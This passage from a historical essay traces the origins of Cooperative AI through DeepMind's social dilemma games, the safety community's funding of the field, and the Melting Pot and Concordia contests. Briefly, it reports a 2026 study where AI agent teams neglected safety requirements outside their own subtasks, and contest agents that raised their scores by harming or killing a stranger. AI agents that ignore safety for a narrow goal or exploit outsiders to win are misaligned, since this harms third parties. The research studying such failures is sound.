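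To show that this emphasis was lopsided, Dafoe and colleagues point to a classification of simple games. Each game has two players with two moves each, and the classification considers only how each player ranks the four outcomes. There are 24 possible rankings per player, which gives $24 \times 24 = 576$ tables. Swapping the rows or the columns only renames the moves, so each game appears four times, leaving 144 distinct games. The two players' rankings are exact opposites in 24 of the tables, or 6 of the games. In the other 138 games, both players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, so they have some common interest. This does not show how often each kind of game comes up in life, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare.

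They also analysed citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" as a rough guide to what kind of game a paper was about. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers.

These numbers support Dafoe and colleagues' case less than they might seem to. They suggest that machine learning had neglected cooperation, but also that the rest of multi-agent research had not been preoccupied with conflict. The sequential social dilemma team had been working on mixed-motive games since 2017, so for them the call to move towards social dilemmas mostly described what they were already doing. Dafoe and colleagues themselves remark that multi-agent reinforcement learning "seems to be naturally reorienting" towards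 games of common interest, and that the study of mixed motives is growing too.

The reply is stronger on the questions the agenda adds. The agenda organises the field around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. DeepMind's early experiments largely lacked the last three, although some researchers had begun to add communication to sequential social dilemmas by 2018.

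The agenda also covers when cooperation does harm. Firms that cooperate on prices cheat their customers, and criminals benefit from reputation systems as much as honest traders do. An agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats as well. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers investigate the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance. One of their reasons is that gains in coercive skill partly cancel out when everyone has them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The 2017 definition of a social dilemma excludes the question of harm to people outside the game because it counts only the players' payoffs.

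In December 2020 the new field consisted of a research plan and a workshop, and researchers might never take up the questions a plan adds. The comparison with biology is therefore somewhat generous, since biology had results of its own. The paper's word "bet" is more accurate, because the conversations had yet to take place.

### Vertical and horizontal problems

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish their field from AI alignment by separating two kinds of coordination problem. A vertical problem arises between a principal, a person whose wishes take priority, and a machine that acts for that person. A horizontal problem arises between two or more principals whose wishes all count.

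Suppose two people each have an AI assistant, and the assistants must agree on a meeting date. Getting each assistant to do what its owner wants is a vertical problem, while settling on a date despite the owners' different preferences is a horizontal one. Two perfectly loyal assistants could still fail to agree if each held out for its owner's favourite day until no free dates were left.

When alignment succeeds, the person and the machine want the same thing, which Dafoe and colleagues regard as an edge case of cooperation. When it falls short, researchers look for ways to keep the person in control. Cooperative AI instead takes the agents' basic preferences as given and mainly studies how they can bargain, build trust and keep promises. Dafoe and colleagues are not completely consistent about this boundary. They list alignment among the areas that Cooperative AI integrates and include it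 in a diagram of the many forms of cooperation, but also say that the problem of aligning a machine is largely outside the field.

DeepMind's social dilemma experiments fall on the horizontal side of this scheme, because each agent in Gathering has its own reward and neither has authority over the other. The fit is a little awkward, since horizontal problems are supposed to involve principals whose welfare matters, and no one benefits when a neural network collects an apple. But they fit the vertical side far worse, because the researchers never asked whether an agent was doing what a person wanted.

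*Cooperative AI*, a later wiki entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, draws the boundary differently. It says that the field can also count as part of AI safety, because failures of cooperation could lead to existential risks. This is compatible with the vertical and horizontal distinction if "safety" covers more than alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* supports that broader meaning by arguing that bargaining could break down even between superintelligent systems that are each aligned. But Dafoe and colleagues wanted to define their field precisely enough to keep it distinct from neighbouring ideas such as "aligned AI", and that distinction has clearly blurred somewhat.

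This view can also make the history look tidier than it was. The Center on Long-Term Risk article takes its problem from two agendas, Jesse Clifton's 2019 agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI and the 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues. The 2020 agenda does not cite Clifton's, though the two are close enough in subject that a reader might assume the later one grew out of the earlier.

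### The 2021 comment in *Nature*

Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, a four-page comment in *Nature* in 2021. The University of Waterloo lists the co-authors as Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Graepel. Of the six, only Graepel had worked on the 2017 paper, though Hadfield had co-written the silly-rules study. Leibo, Hughes and McKee were not co-authors this time.

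Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the comment for the Alignment Newsletter, says it contrasts Cooperative AI with building autonomous systems, usually for settings with no one else in them. The 2020 agenda had mainly contrasted Cooperative AI with work on zero-sum games. Neither contrast distinguishes it from research on sequential social dilemmas, which were social and mixed-motive from the start.

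According to the University of Waterloo's account of the comment, Cooperative AI must connect with the wider science of cooperation to succeed, and AI researchers will need to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, anthropologists, economists and others. DeepMind's team had already borrowed from several of these fields for its experiments on shared resources and norms, so part of this programme described what that team, at least, had already done.

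The same account calls for AI that "aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values". This wording is closer to the language of alignment than the agenda's statement that the field takes preferences as given. However, "fairly" suggests that the AI must satisfy several people, which would make this a horizontal problem again.

### Relabelling as a description and as an accusation

"They gave old research a new name" can be a neutral description or an accusation that researchers adopted the name for money or prestige while knowing that it added nothing.

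For the neutral statement to hold, the same people should have been asking the same questions with the same methods before and after the name appeared, and the earlier work should appear under the new name. There is good evidence of this for sequential social dilemmas up to 2020. The games and the definition existed before the name, four of the people who wrote the agenda had worked on them, and the agenda cites some of the results as examples of Cooperative AI. The statement is less convincing for Cooperative AI as a whole, which covers many other areas and includes questions that did not come up in the earlier experiments. Experiments that researchers would not have run without the new framing would be evidence against the statement.

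The charge of opportunism needs evidence of motive, which publications seldom provide. Such evidence would include letters or minutes in which the authors discuss the name's value to funders, or grant applications that describe an unchanged project in new words. Money offered after August 2019 could not explain why Dafoe and colleagues began to write, but it could explain why others later adopted their term.

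The naming argument is not conclusive. Dafoe and colleagues plainly wanted a name that would make the research look socially valuable, but they said so in print and gave their reasons, which people with something to hide don't usually do. They also didn't invent the social purpose, since Leibo and his co-authors had already expressed practical hopes for such research when DeepMind announced it in 2017. Graepel has since joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's board of trustees, which shows that he has a stake in the field's success, but a researcher who sincerely believed in the field might well have done the same.

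## The view that the AI safety community shaped the field

The 2020 agenda cites very little AI-safety decision theory, but members of the AI safety community commented on drafts, set up organisations and decided who got grants in Cooperative AI. This involvement is the best evidence that the community shaped the field. Most of it dates from 2019 or later, though, and only one of the personal links goes back to the 2017 experiments.

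### The people behind the 2020 agenda

When Allan Dafoe led the writing of the agenda, his Centre for the Governance of AI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute, which did much to make the dangers of advanced AI an academic subject. Dafoe and colleagues thank 25 people for input and discussion, including Bostrom, Andrew Critch, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah and Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI. They give special thanks to Jan Leike, who also worked on alignment; the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield; and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute.

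An acknowledgement shows that someone had contact with the project, but not what they contributed. A person who reads a draft may suggest an idea, object to one or correct a date. Some of the people thanked were Dafoe's colleagues and would probably have been listed whatever the agenda contained. Dafoe and his co-authors also thank people from other fields, such as the roboticist Peter Stone, and thank DeepMind's multi-agent team for its feedback.

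The agenda's discussion of harmful cooperation may be the best evidence for this view, because multi-agent researchers would probably not have written it on their own. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify skills that help with cooperation more than with coercion. They suggest that skill at "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, may be one, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. They also suggest that contracts binding several parties may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone.

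This is close to differential technological development, Bostrom's term for an idea he had promoted since 2002: speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He may well have influenced the passage. But the worry that a useful skill can also serve as a weapon is just as familiar in international relations, Dafoe's own subject. The agenda's large-scale examples, such as disarmament and pandemic preparedness, fit either background.

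### Toby Ord and the 2017 paper

Ord is the only person with known ties to AI safety whom both papers thank. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues thanked him, Chrisantha Fernando and Peter Sunehag for "fruitful discussions in the lead-up to this work". If anyone from the safety community gave the team an idea before the first experiments, he is the obvious candidate. He co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. A bookshop biography, Google Play's *Toby Ord*, lists DeepMind among the organisations he has advised, but it gives no date or subject, so it doesn't show whether he advised DeepMind before 2017.

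Ord was also qualified by his own research on social dilemmas. In 2002, when he was in the computer science department at the University of Melbourne, he and Alan Blair published simulations of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their paper, *Exploitation and peacekeeping*, extended Axelrod's tournaments to a small society. In each round, every pair of players plays one Prisoner's Dilemma, and all players can see how every other pair has played. A program in Axelrod's tournaments had information only about its own matches, so it couldn't learn from how an opponent treated others or retaliate on another player's behalf.

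Ord and Blair wrote each strategy as a logical formula that states when a player defects. Four of them, in words, are as follows.

| Strategy | When it defects on another player |
|---|---|
| Bully | The other player has never defected on it |
| Vulture | The other player defected on it last round, or has let someone exploit them without ever retaliating |
| Vigilante | The other player defected on anyone last round |
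| Police | The other player defected last round on it, or on someone who had cooperated with everyone the round before |

Vigilantes can't tell an attack from a punishment. If several of them punish the same exploiter, each sees the others defect and punishes them too. Police avoid this because they excuse a player who defects on someone who has just defected.

To compare strategies, Ord and Blair ran a population experiment like Axelrod's, with a game of 100 rounds in each generation. One population began with 500 tit-for-tat players, 500 players who always cooperated and 50 exploiters, which used a harsher variant of Bully. The exploiters multiplied until the unconditional cooperators had died out. When Police replaced the tit-for-tat players, the exploiters died out instead, within 40 generations.

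Policing lowers the payoff of whoever does it, while the whole society shares the benefit. An individual therefore does better to play tit for tat and leave the policing to others. Ord and Blair point out that this is a second dilemma. They consider adding players who punish idle police, but that only creates the same problem one level up.

Ord therefore had much to discuss with Leibo's team besides AI safety. He had worked on the same question, also starting from Axelrod, and had also tried to make the Prisoner's Dilemma more like real social life. The 2017 paper presents its purpose as social science and never mentions the risks of advanced AI. Ord's earlier experiments explain the acknowledgement better than safety concerns do, though they don't show that he contributed anything specific. His players followed fixed formulas and knew the whole history of play, while DeepMind's agents learned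 their behaviour but had no memory. Leibo and colleagues don't cite his paper, whose subject is closer to DeepMind's later work on punishment.

The two explanations are compatible. Ord's safety work may have brought him into contact with DeepMind, and the conversation may then have been about the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In that case, a member of the safety community helped the project, but the ideas he brought were largely Axelrod's. This assessment would change if Ord or Leibo recalled talking about agents predicting or copying one another. Nothing in the finished experiments suggests they did, since the agents didn't reason about each other at all.

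### Who founded and funded the Cooperative AI Foundation

The safety community's part in the field is much easier to document from 2021. The *Nature* comment of 4 May 2021 announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page, the nonprofit began in 2019 and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, the name on the Foundation's current website.

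Dafoe was one of the Foundation's founders. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, also had a large part in setting it up. The group aims to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and it regards conflict between advanced AI systems as one way they could come about. According to the group's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, its staff advised the funder, which made the $15 million commitment partly on their recommendation, and three of them then formed a transition team to set up the new charity.

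An archived page from 2021 lists the Cooperative AI Foundation's five prospective trustees. Ruairi Donnelly chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk. The others were Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dario Amodei, who led the AI company Anthropic. The funder had ties to two of these organizations. It had invested in Anthropic, again partly on the Center's advice, and it also supported the Center, which said it might face serious difficulties without that money.

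The Center wrote its review for potential donors, so it had a reason to claim credit. But it claims only to have "contributed to the scale-up of the field", not to have created it. The Foundation's own pages confirm the funder, the sum and Donnelly's place on the list.

There is also a link to decision theory. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was exploring whether to found an academic institute, possibly at the intersection of decision theory and AI. Its research plans for 2022 included "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that agents too far apart to affect each other may still have reason to cooperate if their decisions are correlated.

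In September 2021 the funder committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* report a further $500,000 for the lab, which was the Foundation's first major grant. The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. It is close to the institute the Center had in mind, although the Center doesn't describe the lab as the outcome of that plan.

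None of this money can explain the 2017 experiments. The Foundation's funding came more than four years after DeepMind announced the experiments, and 21 months after the first draft of the agenda. DeepMind paid for the early research, and the first Cooperative AI workshop took place before the Foundation existed.

The money can affect only which projects researchers take on afterwards. The Cooperative AI Foundation judges proposals by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, criteria that effective altruist funders commonly use. To assess neglectedness, it asks whether the work would happen anyway. It looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support. By these standards, another variant of Gathering might well be a poor candidate if a large company would pay for it anyway.

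The Foundation also asks for "differential progress", research that improves cooperative skills more than it improves skills such as deception. The agenda's discussion of coercion had already raised this question. In 2021 staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk began working out what such progress would mean, and hoped the Foundation would use their results in its benchmarks. In this case, at least, safety researchers were helping to decide what should count as good work in the field.

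People from the original experiments advise and govern the Foundation alongside people from the safety community. Leibo and Edward Hughes are advisers, along with several other researchers in multi-agent learning, and Graepel is now a trustee. So is Jesse Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda and now makes grants for Macroscopic Ventures.

### What safety researchers took from the experiments

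Clifton's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, came out at the end of 2019. Dafoe and colleagues had finished their first draft that August, so the published agenda can't have prompted their work, although the two groups could have exchanged ideas earlier. Concern about s-risks motivated the agenda. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020*, the center had worked in 2019 mainly on s-risks that result from conflicts involving advanced AI, and it planned to spend 2020 on the questions in the agenda. Part of the agenda is about how learning agents solve social dilemmas, which made experiments like DeepMind's relevant to research on s-risks.

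By December 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners", using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It hoped to attract machine-learning researchers as well as effective altruists. Its staff thought the test environments in the existing literature didn't capture the cooperation problems they cared about, so they were adapting this established kind of research to their own purposes by assembling a collection of algorithms and environments.

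A 2021 grant shows the same direction of influence. The Center's fund for reducing s-risks supported research on empirical game-theoretic analysis under Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan. Leibo and colleagues had built their definition on this kind of analysis four years earlier, and the fund had no part in bringing the method to DeepMind.

The timing of the Center's plan also suggests that the Center joined Cooperative AI because the project suited its aims, rather than starting it. In the month the finished agenda appeared, the Center was still planning to build its own field under a different description. Five months later, the funder it advised put $15 million into the subject under Dafoe's name for it. The two sides were working together by then. In 2021 Clifton, Dafoe and four others wrote a paper on normative disagreement, where parties fail to cooperate because they have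 different standards for what a good agreement would be.

Critch and David Krueger's 2020 agenda, ARCHES, gave safety researchers another reason to take an interest. It sorts problems by whether one or several people rely on one or several AI systems, so it treats trouble between different people's systems as a matter of existential safety. Later that year, though, Critch reviewed a range of AI research areas and gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low rating for its help with existential safety. His opinion may not have been typical, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety researchers saw this research as their own.

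Caspar Oesterheld's work is the clearest case of ideas passing from the AI safety community into Cooperative AI. At the first Cooperative AI workshop, in 2020, he and Conitzer presented a paper on "safe Pareto improvements". People who have delegated a game to representatives make such an improvement when they change the representatives' instructions in a way that leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played. Oesterheld had developed some of the ideas at the Foundational Research Institute, a predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the Center's fund later gave him a scholarship for graduate study. He and Conitzer later published their own research agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, on the game theory of highly advanced agents.

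In this case, a researcher, his ideas and part of his funding came into Cooperative AI from the safety community. But the work had little to do with Gathering or Harvest. Oesterheld and Conitzer started from the possibility of designing an agent's instructions in advance, while DeepMind's researchers let their agents learn from rewards and observed what they did.

Leibo and Oesterheld co-authored the Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks. Its lead author, Lewis Hammond, was a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, then joined the team setting up the Foundation, and is now its research director. The report divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Sequential social dilemmas fit most naturally under conflict, which gives them a place in a theory of AI risk that they did not have in 2017. The shared authorship is good evidence that the two groups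 were working together by 2025, but not that they were already doing so in 2017.

Research on the safety of groups of agents has since spread well beyond social dilemmas. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a team of AI agents, one project manager and eight coders all running on the same language model, to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The task's two goals, catching nearly every case and keeping costs down, could not both be met. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's average safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent doing the whole job.

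The agents in the team all worked towards the same goals, so none could gain by exploiting the others. Many did nothing about problems outside their own part of the task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the 2020 agenda, but as part of a separate line of work on cooperation in game theory and reinforcement learning.

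The Cooperative AI Foundation's recent funding also covers this broader subject. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers up to $1 million per project for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting agents, built and deployed by different people. It opens with the question of how to ensure safety in such a world. Google DeepMind, where the experiments began, now helps fund this research, so it has also taken up the later safety framing.

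### Whether the claim is about the field or the first experiments

Supporters of this view can reply that safety researchers helped turn scattered research on cooperation into a field with a name, a charity and a set of priorities, even if they did not inspire Gathering and Wolfpack. On that reading, funding from 2021 is good evidence of their influence, because the field was still taking shape.

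This reply is reasonable, and the Foundation's records support much of it. But anyone who gives it accepts that the safety community does not explain where sequential social dilemmas came from, and it remains unclear how much difference the community made. The agenda and the workshop came before the Foundation's money, so researchers could start the field without it. It is harder to say whether the field would have lasted or kept the same priorities. Applications that the Foundation rejected, or projects that researchers redesigned to meet its criteria, would be better evidence of its influence than the size of its budget.

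This view also depends heavily on who counts as part of the AI safety community. If the community includes AI governance researchers at Bostrom's institute, it was involved from the first draft, because the lead author was one of them. If it includes only the people who worked on decision theory, its documented role is much smaller. That role began with a few comments and citations in the agenda and Oesterheld's paper at the workshop, and grew once the Center on Long-Term Risk helped to direct money to the field. The broader definition makes the claim easier to defend, but Dafoe could have brought his concerns about international conflict to DeepMind without bringing any decision theory.

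## Whether Melting Pot and later work changed the research after 2020

If Cooperative AI was more than a new label, researchers who adopted it should have begun to ask different questions, use different methods or draw on different sources. Melting Pot, a collection of games and ready-made players for testing learning agents, is a good place to look for such changes. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it the year after the Cooperative AI agenda appeared, and Leibo, Graepel, Hughes and McKee worked on both.

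### Testing agents with strangers

Researchers test image classifiers on new pictures because a classifier can do well on ones it has already seen by memorising them. In 2021 multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted test of that kind. Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind had already shown in 2017 why this mattered, when they found that agents could do much worse with partners from a different training run.

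Making a new test for a single agent takes a lot of work because each test is in effect a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues saw that tests for groups could take less work, because a player's task depends on who else is playing. Researchers can turn an old game into a new test by bringing in new players, which they can train by reinforcement learning.

Melting Pot calls the game without its players a substrate, meaning the map, objects and rules. It supplies some of the players, called the background population, and the agents under test are the focal population. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. Agents can train in the substrate for any length of time, but they never meet the background players before the test, and their networks don't change during it.

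The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. The substrates include Cleanup and three versions of the commons game, which still has a regrowth rule like Janssen's. Others put the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt into worlds where players walk around. The collection also includes games that aren't social dilemmas, some of pure conflict and some in which everyone wants the same thing.

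Leibo and colleagues explain their aims with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Some scenarios therefore have a few focal agents visit a larger background population and fit in with its behavior. Others make the focal agents the majority and test whether a few strangers can disrupt their cooperation.

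Another kind of scenario has no strangers. The tester fills every role in the game with copies of one trained agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like that. Leibo and colleagues credit the idea to psychologists who study moral judgement. It also slightly resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, a standard case in AI-safety decision theory, but here the agents aren't told that they are playing copies.

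### How DeepMind made the strangers

Most of the background players, or bots, are reinforcement learners too, but their task is easier than that of the focal agents. The designers decided how a bot should behave and rewarded it directly for that behaviour, such as picking up tokens of one colour. For more complicated behaviour, they trained a network to pursue several goals and wrote a short program to switch between them. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning. The designers then ran each candidate with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

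Melting Pot's designers could test for an ability that no agent yet had. In one version of the commons game, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two players must guard a room together. Each has to trust the other to watch the other entrance and not to take too many apples. DeepMind's agents found this very hard to learn, so the designers trained some bots with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Such a bot has only learned to stay away from the line, but it makes a good partner because it guards one entrance and eats only the apples on its own side.

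### One scenario step by step

In the Melting Pot version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players walk around collecting green tokens, which stand for cooperating, and red tokens, which stand for defecting. When one player hits another with a beam, the two have an encounter. Each plays a mixture of the two moves in proportion to the tokens it holds. If $v$ and $w$ are the two players' mixtures and $A$ is the payoff table, the player who fired receives

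$$r = v^{\top} A\, w, \qquad A=\begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 4 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

With the 2017 paper's payoffs, if a player with three green tokens and one red token fires at a player with only green ones, the first player gets $\tfrac34\times 3+\tfrac14\times 4=3.25$ and the second gets $\tfrac34\times 3+\tfrac14\times 0=2.25$. The player with the lower reward loses its tokens and drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. In a tie, the player who fired stays in.

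In one scenario, a single focal agent visits seven bots that cooperate at first. Once its partners have defected on it twice, a bot tries to defect on everyone until the episode ends. The tester adds up the focal agent's reward in each episode, averages it over episodes to get a return $\bar R$, and converts that into a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar R-\bar R_{\min}}{\bar R_{\max}-\bar R_{\min}}$$

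Here $\bar R_{\min}$ and $\bar R_{\max}$ are the returns of the worst and best agents in that scenario. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" that has trained on the test. In scenarios with several focal agents, $\bar R$ is their average return, excluding the bots' rewards.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. They trained a selfish version of each, where an agent learns from its own reward, and a prosocial version, where the players share their rewards. The first column of numbers below gives the return when agents play only with their training group.

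| Agent | Return with its own group | Return with the seven bots | Score with the bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 7.1 | 52.3 | 0.85 |
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 8.7 | 0.07 |
| OPRE, selfish | 7.1 | 46.8 | 0.75 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 7.5 | 0.04 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 7.3 | 33.3 | 0.51 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 10.1 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Exploiter | – | 60.8 | 1 |

When playing among themselves, the prosocial agents earned more than twice as much as the selfish ones, but they did little better than a random agent when playing with the bots.

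The selfish agents most likely learned to defect on each other, since they earned so little among themselves. The designers had thought the best strategy was probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect, but this result suggests otherwise. An agent can earn at most 4 per encounter, so the selfish A3C agent needed more than thirteen encounters per episode to average 52.3. A likely explanation is that a defector wins its encounters with cooperators, stays in the game with its tokens, and can move on to the next cooperator before enough bots retaliate. When the bots retaliated after a single defection, the same agent's return fell to 32.9. But it earned only 30.9 from bots that always cooperated, so the returns also depend on other details of how the bots play.

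### Why prosocial training often failed

Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern across much of the collection. Prosocial agents learned to cooperate with partners that always cooperated back, and had no defence against partners that didn't. In the Stag Hunt game, prosocial OPRE agents averaged 41.6 among themselves, while selfish ones averaged 29.5. When a single agent joined seven bots that hunted hares, the prosocial agent scored 2.4 and the selfish one 26.4.

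Cleanup was the main exception. Selfish agents of all three kinds earned nothing in their own groups, because nobody cleaned the water, while prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 188.6. But when copies of a single prosocial V-MPO agent filled all seven places, the average fell to 13.5. The agents had presumably divided the work, so a group of copies had too many cleaners or too many eaters.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that an agent will have to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation, much as tit for tat did in Axelrod's tournaments. The prosocial agents usually helped the bots they met, raising the bots' average reward. They can be judged better or worse than the selfish agents, depending on whose reward is counted.

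### What came from Axelrod and what came from machine learning

Leibo and colleagues make the comparison with Axelrod themselves. They cite him as an example of game theory's long history of competitions between strategies from different researchers, and write that an entrant needs to generalise because it has to play the other entries. They also cite him for "grim trigger", the strategy of never forgiving a defection, which several of their bots follow.

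Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments played each other, so a strategy's success depended on what other people submitted. In Melting Pot the opponents are fixed, which makes results from different years comparable but means the designers decide how those opponents behave. The visits also resemble the situations Axelrod and Hamilton considered when they asked whether a few cooperators could get a foothold in a population and whether a few defectors could break into one. But Melting Pot has no generations, and successful agents don't become more common.

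The new emphasis on strangers was a change from 2017, when Leibo and his co-authors asked what selfish agents learn to do with each other. Melting Pot justifies the change with a goal from machine learning. It was meant to be the kind of shared test that had helped research on image recognition, and it describes the lack of one as an obstacle to progress in its own field.

Leibo and colleagues discuss safety mainly in a passage on secondary measures. They suggest that an agent's effect on the bots may indicate how it would affect people, and that testers could look for harm to players outside the focal group. They connect this with research on value alignment and AI safety, and the fair sharing of benefits with the Cooperative AI agenda. Their equality measure, though, is the one DeepMind used in the commons game in 2017. In this passage they propose a new use for the experiments but do not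 explain why they built them.

### The second version and the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the collection. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) counts 50 environments, of which 37 are not zero-sum. Researchers can use these games without studying the same questions as Melting Pot. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of communication between learning agents, uses four of the games but leaves out the tests with strangers. It also gives every agent the sum of all the rewards, which removes any conflict of interest.

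The Cooperative AI label is much more prominent in a contest at NeurIPS in 2023. The organisers called it "a Cooperative AI contest" in their proposal, *Melting Pot Contest*. They came from DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic and several universities, and included Leibo, Clifton, Hammond, Conitzer and Hadfield-Menell. DeepMind and the Foundation sponsored the contest, which offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 of computing for entrants who lacked resources.

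*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest that attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, though only 23 teams reached the final evaluation. Teams had to submit agents for four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup, a game about which colour of berry to plant, and one about claiming territory. The organisers tested these agents in 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes for each entry. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the best result among earlier DeepMind agents, and eight of the 23 teams scored higher.

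A set of hand-written programs came first. Its designers wrote a separate program for each game, watched how it played and corrected its weaknesses. The programs could search for a route to a goal, avoid places where opponents might hit them, and tell their own side from strangers.

That last ability exposed a flaw in how the contest was scored. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they calculate as the sum of everyone's rewards. But they ranked the teams by the focal agents' rewards alone. In one recorded episode of the territory game, two focal agents worked together to kill the only stranger and then shared the territory. This helped their score even though it harmed the stranger.

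Many of the high-scoring teams left the strangers badly off, and the problem was worst among hand-written programs. Trivedi and colleagues admit they had not expected people to exploit the difference between the two groups, and say several measures of welfare would have worked better. The 2021 paper had already proposed one such measure, the effect on the bots.

The top two teams also ranked so high because of very good results in a few games. In a closer analysis of eight entries, the overall winner was the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Beyond the high score* (2025) continues this analysis by replacing a single ranking with a profile of each entry's abilities, and uses the profiles to predict how the entry will do in other scenarios.

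Trivedi and colleagues say they want "differential" progress in cooperative skills, which the Foundation also looks for in the research it funds, and they cite the agenda for the problem. DeepMind's 2017 experiments did not have this aim. But the task was less new than its justification, since Lerer and Peysakhovich had already tried to build an agent that could cooperate safely with strangers.

### From grid worlds to conversation

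The next contest, at NeurIPS in 2024, used agents that talk and ran on Concordia, software that DeepMind researchers had released in 2023 for simulating groups of people with language models. Each player is a program that sends questions to a language model and describes the action it is attempting in ordinary sentences. A Game Master, like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game, determines what happens and tells the players what they see.

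The organisers listed in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* show how far the two communities had merged by then. Chandler Smith, listed first, worked for the Foundation. Clifton appears as both a Foundation analyst and a lead researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and four of the others worked at Google DeepMind. The Foundation's *Concordia Contest* gives the main goal as building a community of researchers who work on cooperation between language models, with better agents as a secondary goal.

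Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings:

- Contestants in a reality show talk, then play rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.
- Friends with different tastes try to agree on a pub.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to join a strike that would raise everyone's wages but costs each striker a day's pay.
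- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

They say these problems are similar in structure to sequential social dilemmas. The important difference is that players can now make promises, threats and appeals, which DeepMind's early agents could not.

The contest kept Melting Pot's two kinds of visit, but Smith and colleagues explain them differently. They trace their tests of how an agent copes with different populations to a question in evolutionary game theory, whether a pattern of behaviour can withstand mutations, and they cite Axelrod and Hamilton. When the tested agents are the majority, the question is whether their cooperation survives a few uncooperative newcomers. Smith and colleagues also follow Schelling in sorting strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones. Their team, led by someone at the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the older theory more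 directly than the Melting Pot paper does.

In all, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same language model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a stronger one. Teams designed the rest of the agent, such as what it kept in memory and which prompts it sent to the model.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each setting with the skills they thought it needed. The average agent's expected score fell by ten to twenty percentage points where those skills included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

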